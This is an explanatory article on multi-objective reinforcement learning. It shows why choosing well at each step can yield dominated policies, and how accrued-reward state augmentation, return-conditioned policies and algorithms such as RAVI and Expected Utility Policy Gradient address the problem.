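# Return-conditioned policies and accrued-reward state augmentation for agents with several objectives

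## Why can good choices at each step add up to a bad policy?

In multi-objective reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to pursue several goals at once, receiving a separate numerical reward for each. If the agent weighs its goals afresh at every step, it can make a series of reasonable choices and still get a result that another series would have beaten on every goal. Return-conditioned policies and accrued-reward state augmentation are two techniques that address this weakness.

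Many tasks have conflicting goals. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes the operators of a dammed lake, who store water through the winter to irrigate farms later but raise the risk of a flood by doing so. Engineers often combine such goals into one score by hand, try out the resulting agent, and change the score when they dislike something it does. Hayes and colleagues object that this leaves the trade-off to the engineers' guesswork, when the people responsible for the lake should decide it.

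### Comparing policies on several objectives

The usual model of such a task is the multi-objective Markov decision process (MOMDP), which has a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function. The reward is a vector with one number per objective, whereas an ordinary Markov decision process has a single number as its reward. For example, the reward (10, 0) gives ten units on objective one and nothing on objective two.

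A policy is the agent's rule for acting. In its simplest form it takes only the current state into account and names an action, or gives a probability for each action. One run of the task from start to finish is an episode, and the return vector is the sum of the reward vectors over that episode:

$$\mathbf{G} = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\,\mathbf{r}_{t}$$

Here $\mathbf{r}_t$ is the reward vector at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma \le 1$ reduces the weight of later rewards. With $\gamma = 1$, the return vector is the sum of the reward vectors. If the environment or the policy involves chance, the return vector varies between episodes, and researchers usually compare policies by their expected return vector, the average over episodes.

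Any two numbers can be ordered, but two vectors sometimes cannot. For example, (8, 2) is better than (3, 6) on objective one and worse on objective two. Pareto dominance orders some pairs without further information. A policy Pareto-dominates another if its return vector is at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one, so a policy with return (8, 2) dominates one with return (7, 2). The Pareto front is the set of return vectors of all policies that no other policy dominates.

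Choosing one point from the front requires a utility function, $u$, which turns a return vector into a single number expressing how good it is. Users often cannot write theirs down, but some policies can be ruled out without it. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) show in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* that if we assume only that more of one objective, with the others unchanged, is always an improvement, a dominated policy scores below the policy that dominates it under every such $u$. Dominance is therefore a useful test of an agent, because a dominated result is a mistake whatever the user's priorities are.

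Where chance plays a part, it matters whether the averaging comes before or after the utility function. The expected scalarised return (ESR) applies the utility function to each episode's return vector and then averages. The scalarised expected return (SER) averages the return vectors and then applies the utility function:

$$\text{ESR} = \mathbb{E}\left[u\left(\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\,\mathbf{r}_{t}\right)\right] \qquad\qquad \text{SER} = u\left(\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\,\mathbf{r}_{t}\right]\right)$$

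A patient choosing a treatment is the standard case for ESR. The treatment trades a cure against side effects, and, as *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) points out, each patient cares about their own outcome, not the average. Suppose each objective has a score and the utility is the smaller of the two. A treatment that gives half the patients (10, 0) and the other half (0, 10) has an average of (5, 5), so its SER is 5. Its ESR is 0, because every patient scores zero on one objective. A treatment that gives everyone (4, 4) scores 4 on both criteria, so it is worse than the first treatment under SER but better under ESR.

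Hayes and colleagues use the daily commute as an example of SER. If the employer is flexible about starting times, a worker can be late on some days and early on others, and only the average over many journeys matters. They add that the same commute becomes an ESR problem if a strict employer fines every late arrival. The criterion therefore depends on how a person uses the policy and can't be determined from the road map alone.

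The choice between ESR and SER changes what an agent learns. In *It's a matter of timescale*, Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) trained agents to draw up a month's rota for three workers handling toxic substances, with each worker's dose as a separate objective and a utility that falls steeply around 400 units a month. The agent trained on ESR rotated the workers so that all three ended near 400, while the agent trained on SER protected the two more experienced workers and let the third take the excess. The researchers present this as an illustration. They ran only three random seeds and used a different learning algorithm for each criterion, so some of the contrast may come from the algorithms.

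### A task with two steps

Good choices at each step can add up to a bad policy even in a deterministic problem with two steps. At step one the agent picks a, with reward (10, 0), or b, with reward (0, 1). At step two it picks c, with reward (1, 0), or d, with reward (0, 10), whatever it did before. Rewards are not discounted. Neither a nor b dominates the other, because a is better on objective one and b is better on objective two. The same holds for c and d. An agent that only rules out dominated options may therefore take either option at each step, and it ends with one of four totals.

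| Step one | Step two | Total | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | c | (11, 0) | on the Pareto front |
| a | d | (10, 10) | on the Pareto front |
| b | d | (0, 11) | on the Pareto front |
| b | c | (1, 1) | (10, 10) beats it on both objectives |

An agent that chooses by coin toss at each step ends with (1, 1) a quarter of the time. An agent that always takes the option with the smaller gap between the two objectives does worse. The gap is 10 for a and 1 for b, then 1 for c and 10 for d, so this agent picks b and c and ends with (1, 1) every time, a tenth of what it could have had on each objective.

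Choices b and c each make sense on their own, but for people with opposite priorities. Choosing b gives up ten units of objective one for one unit of objective two, which suits someone who values objective two more than ten times as highly. That person should then choose d and finish at (0, 11), the highest possible total for objective two. Choosing c gives up ten units of objective two for one unit of objective one, which suits someone with the opposite priorities, who would have started with a and finished at (11, 0). An agent that takes b and then c switches plans halfway, though nothing in the task has changed. It gives up ten units of each objective and gains only one unit of each in return.

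Once the agent has taken b, it can still reach totals of (0, 11) and (1, 1), and neither dominates the other. The total that dominates (1, 1) could only be reached by taking a. So an agent that checks for dominance at step two finds nothing wrong with c, even if it has a perfect record of step one. To rule out b followed by c, it has to rank whole totals in one way and use that ranking at every step.

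Sticking to one kind of action can also produce a bad policy. Roijers and colleagues adapt an example from a 1982 paper by White, with a single state and three actions worth (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). No action dominates another, but an agent that takes the compromise action twice ends at (2, 2), while one that alternates between the other two ends at (3, 3). Over an endless run with discounting, alternation dominates the constant compromise whenever $\gamma$ is above 0.5. This is the reverse of the two-step task, where the steady agent did better than the switching one. In both cases, the quality of a step depends on the other steps taken with it.

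Learning algorithms do make this mistake. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a task with two decision points where an agent must reach a threshold on one objective and then save as much time as it can. The agent chooses its action in each state from estimated returns, and the resulting policy's average returns are Pareto-dominated by those of another available policy. Random outcomes add a separate difficulty in that task, but the earlier two-step task shows that the basic problem can occur without them.

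### What weighted sums avoid and what they miss

The commonest way to train an agent on several objectives escapes the problem altogether. The designer gives each objective a fixed positive weight and adds up the weighted rewards. With weight $w$ on objective one and $1-w$ on objective two, a reward $(x, y)$ scores $wx + (1-w)y$. Weighted sums add up over steps:

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot(\mathbf{r}_1 + \mathbf{r}_2) = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}_1 + \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}_2$$

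The agent can therefore score each step separately, and the step scores sum to the score of the total. In the two-step task, b beats a only if $1-w > 10w$, or $w < 1/11$. Option c beats d only if $w > 10(1-w)$, or $w > 10/11$. No weight meets both conditions, so no weighted-sum agent takes b and then c. A weight below 1/11 leads to (0, 11), a weight above 10/11 leads to (11, 0), and any weight between them leads to (10, 10).

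The argument extends to tasks in which early actions affect later options. Roijers and colleagues note that fixed weights turn the MOMDP into an ordinary single-objective process, for which some policy that depends only on the current state is optimal. ESR and SER also become equivalent, because the average of a weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the averages.

Maximising a weighted sum of the objectives rules out some good policies. Roijers and colleagues describe a mining company with three sites: one holds only mineral one, another only mineral two, and a poorer site holds some of each. Suppose the sites yield (11, 0), (0, 11) and (4, 4) kilos. None of these dominates another, so all three lie on the Pareto front. With weight $w$ on mineral one and $1-w$ on mineral two, the mixed site always scores 4, while the other two score $11w$ and $11(1-w)$, the larger of which is at least 5.5.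 No choice of weights selects the mixed site, though an owner who wants to keep clients for both minerals may well prefer it. The point (4, 4) lies in a hollow of the front, below the straight line that joins its neighbours, and the maximum of a weighted sum never falls there.

Weighted sums can miss most of a front when it has concave regions like this. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, tested this on Deep Sea Treasure, a small grid world in which a submarine looks for treasure. More valuable treasure lies farther away, and each move carries a penalty of one. Their version has a concave front of ten points. They trained agents with eleven weightings, from all weight on one objective to all weight on the other, and averaged the results over ten trials. Agents using weighted sums found two of the ten points, both at the extremes. Agents using the Chebyshev function,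 which scores an outcome by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point, found three. Pareto Q-learning, an algorithm that learns many non-dominated policies at once, found nine.

The loss barely lowers hypervolume, a common metric that measures the volume of outcomes a set of return vectors dominates above a fixed reference point. The two extreme points alone reached 777.7 out of a possible 801.8, about 97 percent. The result also depends on the shape of the front. On Four-Room, a larger grid world with three objectives and an unknown front, Shah and Jeewa found that weighted sums did better than the Chebyshev function, with a hypervolume of 71.4 against 49.

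How much a hollow in the Pareto front matters depends on whether the user accepts randomness. If the mining company tossed a coin each time to choose between the two rich sites, its average haul would be (5.5, 5.5), which dominates the mixed site's (4, 4). *Multi-Objective Causal Bandits* (2026) builds on the fact that an option no single alternative dominates can still be dominated by a random mix of alternatives. A mixture policy picks one of several policies at random at the start and follows it to the end. Roijers and colleagues prove that, for any policy, some mixture of policies that weighted sums can find matches or dominates its expected return. Weighted sums are therefore sufficient for a user who cares about average returns and accepts randomness.

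Choosing between policies at random doesn't help a user who cares about each episode, because every run still ends at (11, 0) or (0, 11). Roijers and colleagues add that deciding a patient's treatment by coin toss may be inappropriate anyway. The loss therefore affects deterministic policies, which a doctor or a dam operator is likely to insist on.

A utility function that rewards balance, such as the smaller of the two totals, cannot simply replace the weights, because the utility of the totals is not the sum of the utilities at each step. In the two-step task, each of the four options contains a zero, so an agent that applies this utility to each reward scores every option and every plan 0. Applied to the totals, it gives 10 to a followed by d, 1 to b followed by c, and 0 to the other two plans. Most reinforcement-learning algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, which splits the value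 of a state into the immediate reward and the value of what follows. Hayes and colleagues show that a non-linear utility breaks this split.

The rewards an agent has already collected then affect what it should do next. Roijers and colleagues take the same utility and consider a state where the agent chooses between (4, 4) and (0, 5). If it arrives with (5, 0), choosing (0, 5) brings its total to (5, 5), with a utility of 5, while (4, 4) would bring it to (9, 4), with a utility of 4. If it arrives with (3, 3), it should choose (4, 4) and finish at (7, 7), since (0, 5) would leave it at (3, 8). The right action differs even though the state is the same, so a policy that considers only the state must choose the wrong action in one of the two cases.

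In *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) suggest accrued-reward state augmentation for algorithms that learn with a non-linear utility. This method appends the reward collected so far to the environment's state, so that the agent can rank complete totals at every step. A return-conditioned policy takes a desired return vector as an input and subtracts each reward from it as the reward arrives. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022) uses this idea to try to reach every point on the Pareto front.

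## How does adding the reward so far to the state restore consistency?

Accrued-reward state augmentation gives the agent a running total of what it has collected. At step $t$, the accrued reward is the discounted sum of the reward vectors from the episode so far:

$$\mathbf{c}_t = \sum_{i=0}^{t-1} \gamma^{i}\,\mathbf{r}_i$$

The accrued reward vector $\mathbf{c}$ starts at zero and equals the return vector $\mathbf{G}$ after the last step. (The bold $\mathbf{c}$ is unrelated to option c in the two-step task.) The augmented state combines this vector with the environment's state $s$ and, in the full version, the step number, giving $(s, \mathbf{c}, t)$. A policy that takes the augmented state as input can choose different actions in the same situation, depending on the reward the agent has already collected, but it must keep receiving rewards to do so. Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective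 Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, credit the term "augmented state" to Geibel, who used it in a 2006 paper on decision processes with constraints.

Adding the reward so far to the state suits expected scalarised returns (ESR), which scores each episode by its own total reward. Scalarised expected returns (SER) also depends on what happens in other episodes, so the reward so far in the current episode may not be enough to restore consistency.

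### A choice that depends on luck

Vamplew and Foale give a small task that an agent cannot solve without the accrued reward. The environment first gives a reward of (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability, whatever the agent does. The agent then reaches a single state, where it chooses between a reward of (4, 0) and a reward of (0, 4), and the episode ends. The utility is the smaller of the total rewards for the two objectives.

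An agent that can see its accrued reward picks whichever reward it has not yet received, so it always ends at (4, 4), with a utility of 4.

An agent that observes only the current state has to choose its second reward without knowing the first. Suppose it picks (4, 0) with probability $p$. If the first reward was (4, 0), it reaches (4, 4) with probability $1-p$, and if the first reward was (0, 4), it does so with probability $p$. The two cases are equally likely, so it reaches (4, 4) in half of all episodes whatever $p$ is. The other episodes end at (8, 0) or (0, 8), which have zero utility, so the average utility is 2. More training would not help, because the right action depends on the first reward, which is missing from the policy's input.

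### Planning backwards from the final total

Suppose an episode lasts $T$ steps. Let $V_t(s, \mathbf{c})$ be the best expected utility the agent can still achieve at step $t$, in state $s$, with accrued reward $\mathbf{c}$. Two equations determine it:

$$V_T(s, \mathbf{c}) = u(\mathbf{c})$$

$$V_t(s, \mathbf{c}) = \max_a \; \mathbb{E}\left[V_{t+1}\left(s',\, \mathbf{c} + \gamma^{t}\mathbf{r}\right)\right]$$

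The expectation is over the next state $s'$ and the reward $\mathbf{r}$ that follow action $a$. Unlike in the ordinary Bellman equation, the reward is added to the running total, and the utility function is applied only once, at the end of the episode.

In Vamplew and Foale's example, an agent that arrives with (4, 0) compares $u(8, 0) = 0$ with $u(4, 4) = 4$, so the value of that augmented state is 4. By symmetry, the value of arriving with (0, 4) is also 4. The value at the start is the average of the two, 4.

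No policy does better than one that follows this recursion, not even a policy that remembers every past event or randomises its choices. To prove this, let $h$ be the full history of an episode up to step $t$, ending in state $s$ with accrued reward $\mathbf{c}$, and let $J^{\pi}_t(h)$ be the expected utility of following policy $\pi$ from there. We need to show that $J^{\pi}_t(h) \le V_t(s, \mathbf{c})$ for every $\pi$.

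At the end of the episode both sides equal $u(\mathbf{c})$, so the claim holds at step $T$. Now suppose it holds at step $t+1$. At step $t$ the policy takes each action $a$ with some probability $\pi(a \mid h)$, and therefore

$$J^{\pi}_t(h) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid h)\,\mathbb{E}\left[J^{\pi}_{t+1}(h')\right] \le \sum_a \pi(a \mid h)\,\mathbb{E}\left[V_{t+1}(s', \mathbf{c} + \gamma^t \mathbf{r})\right] \le V_t(s, \mathbf{c})$$

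The first inequality follows from the assumption about step $t+1$. The last one holds because an average cannot exceed the largest of the numbers being averaged, which here is $V_t$. Repeating the argument one step earlier each time proves the claim for step 0.

A policy that always takes a maximising action turns both inequalities into equalities, so it is optimal. It can be deterministic and needs only $(s, \mathbf{c}, t)$ as input. The proof assumes that the action set is finite, that next states and rewards depend only on the current state and action, and that the utility depends on the past only through the accrued reward.

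The recursion also explains why the agent no longer switches plans halfway. At step one, it evaluates each action using the value of the augmented state that the action leads to. When it reaches that state, it maximises the same value, so at step two it acts as it assumed it would at step one.

Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, prove the same result and call it an extended form of Bellman optimality. They begin with a value function that takes the whole past trajectory as input, then show by induction that the accrued reward and the number of steps left can replace the trajectory. Mertens and colleagues remark that memory can always be encoded in the state, and the proof shows that ESR requires only one number per objective and a step count.

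### Why the clock matters

The step number determines how many steps remain and how much discounting shrinks the next reward. A numerical version of an example by Peng and colleagues shows the effect of discounting. The utility is $x + y^2$, where $x$ and $y$ are the total rewards on the two objectives, and the discount factor is $\gamma = 0.5$. The agent has an accrued reward of (0, 0.4) and must choose between rewards of (1, 1) and (2, 0), after which the episode ends.

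If the agent reached this state after one step, discounting halves the next reward. Choosing (1, 1) gives a total of (0.5, 0.9) and a utility of 1.31, while (2, 0) gives (1, 0.4) and 1.16. If the agent reached it after three steps, discounting cuts the next reward to an eighth. Choosing (1, 1) then gives a utility of about 0.401, and (2, 0) gives 0.41. The better choice changes even though the state and the accrued reward are the same.

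Peng and colleagues make the stronger claim that a policy without the clock can get an arbitrarily small fraction of the best achievable utility. Their example does not establish this. The action corresponding to (1, 1) gives half as much reward as the alternative on objective one and more on objective two, so an agent that always takes it keeps at least half of the best utility. The example does prove that the best action can depend on the clock.

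*Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a version of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state. This version adds both the accrued reward and the time step to the state. The paper reports no known earlier work that identified the need for the time step in multi-objective Q-learning.

### Turning the utility into an ordinary reward

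Standard reinforcement-learning algorithms expect one number as the reward at each step. The augmented state makes it possible to supply one without changing the goal. At each step, the agent receives the change in utility that its action has caused:

$$\tilde{r}_t = u(\mathbf{c}_{t+1}) - u(\mathbf{c}_t)$$

When we add these up over an episode, every intermediate term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and only the ends remain:

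$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \tilde{r}_t = u(\mathbf{c}_T) - u(\mathbf{c}_0) = u(\mathbf{G}) - u(\mathbf{0})$$

The term $u(\mathbf{0})$ is the same for every policy, so maximising the expected sum of these rewards is equivalent to maximising ESR. The result is an ordinary single-reward decision process over the augmented states. The sum must not be discounted again, because $\mathbf{c}$ already includes the discounting and a second discount would stop the terms cancelling.

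Kim, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *AETDICE*, use this reward to learn policies from a fixed dataset of past episodes. They set the reward for the first step to the utility of the first reward vector, which removes the constant and makes the sum equal the episode's utility. Earlier work on ESR gave the whole utility as reward at the last step. That is equally correct, but Kim and colleagues argue that spreading the reward over the episode gives a learning algorithm more to learn from.

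How much it helps depends on the utility. If the utility is the smaller of the two totals, an agent that takes a and then d in the two-step task receives 0 for a and 10 for d. Option a makes the 10 possible but earns nothing itself, so the algorithm still has to work out the value of a from the later reward.

Applying the utility function to each reward vector separately is a different method, which Mertens and colleagues call returns of scalarised rewards. They consider it appropriate when the combination of rewards at a single moment matters in itself, for example to penalise a dangerous condition. It cannot replace applying the utility function to total rewards, as the zero scores in the two-step task showed.

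### The two-step task with and without a utility function

Take the two-step task again, with the smaller total as the utility. At step two, the agent compares complete totals.

| After step one | Total with c | Total with d | Best utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, accrued (10, 0) | (11, 0), utility 0 | (10, 10), utility 10 | 10 |
| b, accrued (0, 1) | (1, 1), utility 1 | (0, 11), utility 0 | 1 |

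Option a is worth 10 and option b is worth 1, so the agent takes a and then d. The row for b shows that an agent that had taken b would choose c and finish at (1, 1), which is the best it could do from there under this utility. The agent avoids the dominated result by not taking b.

The argument works for any utility under which more of one objective is always an improvement. In a deterministic task, an optimal policy for such a utility never ends at a total that another available total dominates, because the dominating total would have scored higher. The smaller-total utility doesn't quite meet this condition because it gives (10, 10) and (10, 12) the same score, so an optimal policy could end at (10, 10). Adding a tiny multiple of the sum of the totals to the utility would give (10, 12) the higher score.

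Without a utility function, adding the accrued reward to the state does not prevent the mistake. After the agent takes b, dominance does not rule out c, because neither (1, 1) nor (0, 11) dominates the other. Looking ahead at step one does not rule out b either, because b can lead to (0, 11), which is on the Pareto front. If the agent chooses at random among the actions that remain, it ends at (1, 1) a quarter of the time, as often as the coin-tossing agent with no memory.

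The running total includes the reward the agent has received, but not what it gave up by taking b. It also doesn't commit the agent to a plan, so it doesn't protect against a change of priorities. If the agent uses a weighted sum with a weight of 0.05 on objective one at step one, and the user then raises that weight to 0.95, the agent takes b and then c even if it tracks its accrued reward perfectly.

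One way to commit the agent is to fix one utility function for the whole episode. Another is to list the Pareto front at the start and allow only actions that keep at least one of its points reachable. After b, the only reachable point on the front is (0, 11), so the agent must take d. A return-conditioned policy picks one point from the front and aims for it.

### When the agent can do without the accrued reward

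If the utility is a weighted sum, the accrued reward has no influence on the right action. The scalar reward becomes

$$u(\mathbf{c} + \gamma^t\mathbf{r}) - u(\mathbf{c}) = \gamma^t\,\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}$$

and $\mathbf{c}$ drops out. Kim and colleagues point out that the augmentation is then redundant.

The accrued reward also adds no information if the agent always has the same amount when it reaches a given state. Vamplew and Foale give the examples of a task that gives no reward until its final step, so that the accrued reward is zero at every decision, and a fully deterministic environment.

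A taxi example from Peng and colleagues shows that even in a deterministic environment, an agent may need to act differently on two visits to the same location. The taxi starts in neighbourhood A with three time steps left. A ride within A gives a reward of (1, 0), a ride within B gives (0, 1), and driving between the two gives nothing. The possible totals on the Pareto front are (3, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2). To reach (1, 1), the driver must complete a ride in A, drive to B and complete a ride there. The taxi is therefore in A twice and must take a different action each time, first with an accrued reward of (0, 0) and then with (1, 0).

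A deterministic policy that observes only the neighbourhood cannot do this, and the smaller of its two totals is always 0. The best randomised policy with the same observations serves or drives with equal probability in A and always serves in B. It reaches (1, 1) with probability one quarter, so its average utility is 0.25, while the maximum is 1. In a deterministic environment, the state alone is enough only if the agent visits each state at most once.

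Adding the clock to the state would also solve the taxi problem. With a fixed starting point and no randomness, the best policy is a fixed list of actions, and the agent can use the clock to find its place on the list. It still has to compare complete totals to find the right list. Vamplew and Foale note that value-based algorithms may therefore need the accrued reward in deterministic environments, to compare these totals when they select actions. When the environment involves chance, as in the example with (4, 0) and (0, 4), the agent may also need the accrued reward during the episode to respond to what has happened.

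### The size of the augmented state space

Adding the accrued reward to the state multiplies the number of states. Suppose each step gives a reward of 0 or 1 on each objective, without discounting. After 100 steps, the accrued reward can take up to 101 values per objective. Each environment state then has up to 10,201 combinations with two objectives and about 10.5 billion with five. Discounting adds more, because the same rewards in a different order then give different totals. Kim and colleagues note that with general reward functions the accrued reward varies continuously, so the augmented state space is infinite even if the environment has only a handful of states.

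Peng and colleagues deal with this by rounding. Their algorithm, Reward-Aware Value Iteration (RAVI), assumes that the transition probabilities are known, that rewards are deterministic and lie between 0 and 1, and that the utility function is smooth. RAVI lays a grid with spacing $\alpha$ over the possible accrued rewards, computes the utility of every grid point at the end of the episode, and then works backwards one step at a time. For each state and grid point, it tries every action, adds the action's reward to the accrued reward, rounds the result down to the grid, and looks up the value already computed there. It then stores the best action.

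Their main theorem bounds the loss from rounding. Let $\epsilon$ be the loss in expected utility that the user will tolerate, and let $\delta$ be a distance such that any two totals closer than $\delta$ differ in utility by less than $\epsilon$. With $d$ objectives, $T$ steps and a grid spacing of $\alpha = \delta/(Td)$, RAVI finds a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best possible. This spacing is fine enough because each step of rounding loses less than $\alpha$ on each objective, so over $T$ steps and $d$ objectives the recorded total drifts from the true one by less than $Td\alpha = \delta$.

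Peng and colleagues give the running time as

$$O\left(|S|^2\,|A|\,\left(\frac{d\,T^2}{\delta}\right)^{d}\right)$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. A search over all possible histories would take time exponential in the length of the episode. RAVI's running time is polynomial in the length of the episode and in the number of states, but exponential in the number of objectives.

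The guarantee requires a very large grid even for small problems. One of the paper's utilities adds up $\ln(x_i + 1)$ over the objectives, where $x_i$ is the total on objective $i$. With two objectives, 100 steps and a tolerance of 1, the theorem requires a spacing of 0.0025, which means 40,000 grid values per objective and 1.6 billion grid points. With five objectives, the same formula gives 250,000 values per objective and about $10^{27}$ points. The guarantee also excludes utilities that jump, such as that of the commuter whose employer fines every late arrival, because no distance $\delta$ is small enough for them. RAVI can still run on such problems, but the guarantee doesn't apply.

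Peng and colleagues add an exploration procedure for when the environment's probabilities are unknown. The agent tries the least-tested action in each state until it has reliable statistics, runs RAVI on the part of the environment those statistics cover, and then either accepts the resulting policy or goes to unfamiliar states. They prove that this procedure halts with a near-optimal policy after a number of steps polynomial in the size of the problem, though again exponential in the number of objectives. The procedure needs the best achievable utility as an input to decide when to stop. They did not test it in experiments.

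### What the experiments tested

Peng and colleagues tested RAVI on two grid worlds, using a spacing of 1 and no discounting. In Taxi, a driver on a 15 by 15 grid carries one passenger at a time and has 100 steps to serve between two and five queues of passengers, each a separate objective. In Scavenger, an agent has 20 steps to collect resources while avoiding enemies. They compared RAVI with weighted sums, a form of Q-learning that considers the accrued reward when choosing actions, and two agents that follow the best policy for each objective in turn for a fixed number of steps.

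The table shows the Taxi scores for one utility (the geometric mean of the queues' totals) and the hours RAVI took for two utilities. The power mean with exponent 0.9 is close to a plain average.

| Queues | RAVI, geometric mean | Best competitor | RAVI hours, geometric mean | RAVI hours, power mean (0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.56 | 6.41 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 5.00 | 3.46 | 0.30 | 2.10 |
| 4 | 2.19 | 1.60 | 0.65 | 36.72 |
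| 5 | 2.31 | 1.18 | 1.46 | 118.63 |

RAVI had the highest score in 19 of the 22 comparisons across both environments. The weighted-sum agent scored zero in Taxi under every utility except the power mean with exponent 0.9.

The three comparisons that RAVI lost are hard to reconcile with the theory. The smallest reward in these environments is one unit, so a spacing of 1 should involve no rounding, and the recursion should find the exact optimum. Yet with two queues and the smaller total as the utility, RAVI scored 3.00 and one of the turn-taking agents scored 4.07. RAVI itself found a policy with a higher smaller total when it maximised a different utility, a power mean with exponent −10. It scored 5.279 in all ten runs, which matches five deliveries for one queue and six for the other, a smaller total of 5.

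The running times suggest an explanation. For a given grid spacing, the theoretical running time does not depend on the utility the user chooses, but with five queues RAVI took from 0.04 to 118.63 hours depending on the utility. The runs probably did not all search tables of the same size, and a table that is too small could cut off the best totals. If so, the set-up is at fault, not the recursion, but we can't assume the scores are exact optima.

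In Taxi, coarsening the grid to a spacing of 1.5 lowered the two-queue score for the geometric mean from 7.56 to 7.08, and at a spacing of 2 or more every score was zero. Peng and colleagues attribute this to rewards in Taxi being rare. A grid that coarse can round away a single delivery, so the algorithm never records progress.

Both environments have deterministic transitions and rewards, so a fixed list of actions would do as well as any policy that monitors the accrued reward. The experiments therefore show only what an agent gains by planning over complete totals. They do not test whether RAVI's policies respond well to good or bad luck, as an agent must in the example with (4, 0) and (0, 4). Peng and colleagues leave stochastic environments to future work.

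## How are accrued-reward agents trained, and what do they need once deployed?

RAVI requires the environment's probabilities, and it stores a value for every combination of state, step and rounded total. For larger tasks, researchers train neural networks on experience instead. A network that takes the accrued reward as an input can generalise between similar totals, so it doesn't need a table. It still has to learn from a utility that depends on the complete episode, and it needs its running total whenever it acts, including after training ends.

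### Learning from the utility of whole episodes

The simplest approach changes one term in a standard algorithm. Policy gradient is a family of methods that adjust a policy directly, without first estimating the value of each action. The agent runs an episode, and the algorithm then makes each action it took more likely in proportion to the reward that followed. It does this by reducing a loss:

$$L = -\sum_t R_t \,\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

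Here $R_t$ is the discounted reward from step $t$ onwards, and $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability the policy gave to the action the agent took. The algorithm changes the network's parameters slightly, and the agent then runs new episodes with the updated policy.

With a single objective, the algorithm can ignore the rewards from before step $t$, because they add the same amount whatever the agent does next. With a non-linear utility, it can't. Expected Utility Policy Gradient, which Roijers, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2018) introduced in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for the Expected Utility of the Return*, therefore applies the utility to past and future rewards together:

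$$L = -\sum_t u\left(\mathbf{c}_t + \mathbf{R}^{+}_t\right) \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, \mathbf{c}_t, t)$$

The vector $\mathbf{R}^{+}_t$ is the reward from step $t$ to the end, discounted to the start of the episode, so $\mathbf{c}_t + \mathbf{R}^{+}_t$ is the return vector $\mathbf{G}$ at every step. Every action in an episode, good or bad, therefore gets the same weight, the utility of $\mathbf{G}$. The algorithm can only separate good actions from bad ones by averaging over many episodes.

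Subtracting $u(\mathbf{c}_t)$ from each weight would reduce this noise without changing the average update, because $u(\mathbf{c}_t)$ does not depend on the action chosen at step $t$. The weight becomes $u(\mathbf{G}) - u(\mathbf{c}_t)$, which is the sum of the later changes in utility. Applying ordinary policy gradient to the utility-change reward from the previous section therefore gives the same average update.

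### What an agent loses without its accrued reward

The new loss uses the accrued reward twice, inside the utility and as an input to the policy. Roijers, Steckelmacher and Nowé tested the two uses separately by training four versions of the algorithm, with and without each use, and averaged the results over 16 runs on two tasks.

In one task, the agent has a limited time to gather fish and wood for a feast. It starts at a river, where each attempt to fish succeeds with probability 0.1. Moving to the woods takes one step, and each attempt to gather wood there succeeds with probability 0.9. Grilling a fish takes two pieces of wood, so the utility is the smaller of the number of fish and half the number of pieces of wood, rounded down.

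Suppose the agent is at the river with five steps left and no wood. If it has two fish, it should leave at once, which gives it four attempts to gather wood and an expected utility of about 1.65. If it has no fish, it should keep fishing for up to two more steps, which gives an expected utility of about 0.17. A policy that observes only the agent's location and the number of steps left must act the same way in both cases.

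The versions whose policies received the accrued reward as input did much better on this task than those without it. Including past rewards in the utility mattered less. The version that left them out of the utility learned slightly faster at first but soon stopped improving, and the full algorithm slowly overtook it.

The other task is a randomly generated process with 100 states, eight actions and four objectives. Its utility is $v_1 + v_2^2 + v_3^2 + 0.1v_4$, where $v_i$ is the total on objective $i$. Here the result was reversed, and versions that left past rewards out of the utility did clearly worse. Because of the squares, an extra unit of objective two is worth more to an agent that already has a lot of it, and a utility based only on future rewards does not account for this. Adding the accrued reward to the policy's input made little difference to the final score and slowed learning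 slightly, because the network had more inputs to learn from.

Roijers, Steckelmacher and Nowé attribute the small difference to the random structure of the task, in which any state can lead to any other and the rewards are highly randomised. In such a task, the totals at a given step are probably similar from one episode to the next, so the agent can already estimate roughly what it has collected from the timestep.

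The algorithm needs the utility only during training, because the utility appears only in the loss, but the policy needs the accrued reward as an input whenever the agent acts. A policy trained on the utility of complete totals, but with only the state and the clock as inputs, can run without a reward signal. It would lose little in the random task but a lot in the fishing task, so it is worth comparing policies with and without the accrued reward before deciding whether to keep measuring rewards after deployment.

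### Learning a distribution over returns

Expected Utility Policy Gradient learns only after an episode ends. Many algorithms avoid this wait with a critic, a network that estimates what will follow from the current state. When the utility is non-linear, it isn't enough for the critic to predict the average return vector. Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues illustrate this with a toy task in a 2025 workshop version of *Multi-Objective Categorical Deep Q-Networks*. In the task's diagram, one action leads to (3, 3) and the other to (10, 0) or (0, 10) with equal probability. The utility is the product of the two totals. As with the medical treatments earlier, the action with the better average return always gives a utility of zero, while the other always gives 9.

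Reymond and others published the multi-objective categorical actor-critic (MOCAC) in 2023. Its critic learns a probability distribution over return vectors. Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues (2026) explain in the conference version of *Multi-Objective Categorical Deep Q-Networks* that this lets the algorithm update its policy mid-episode, using the critic's prediction in place of future rewards. They say the aim is more stable learning from less experience.

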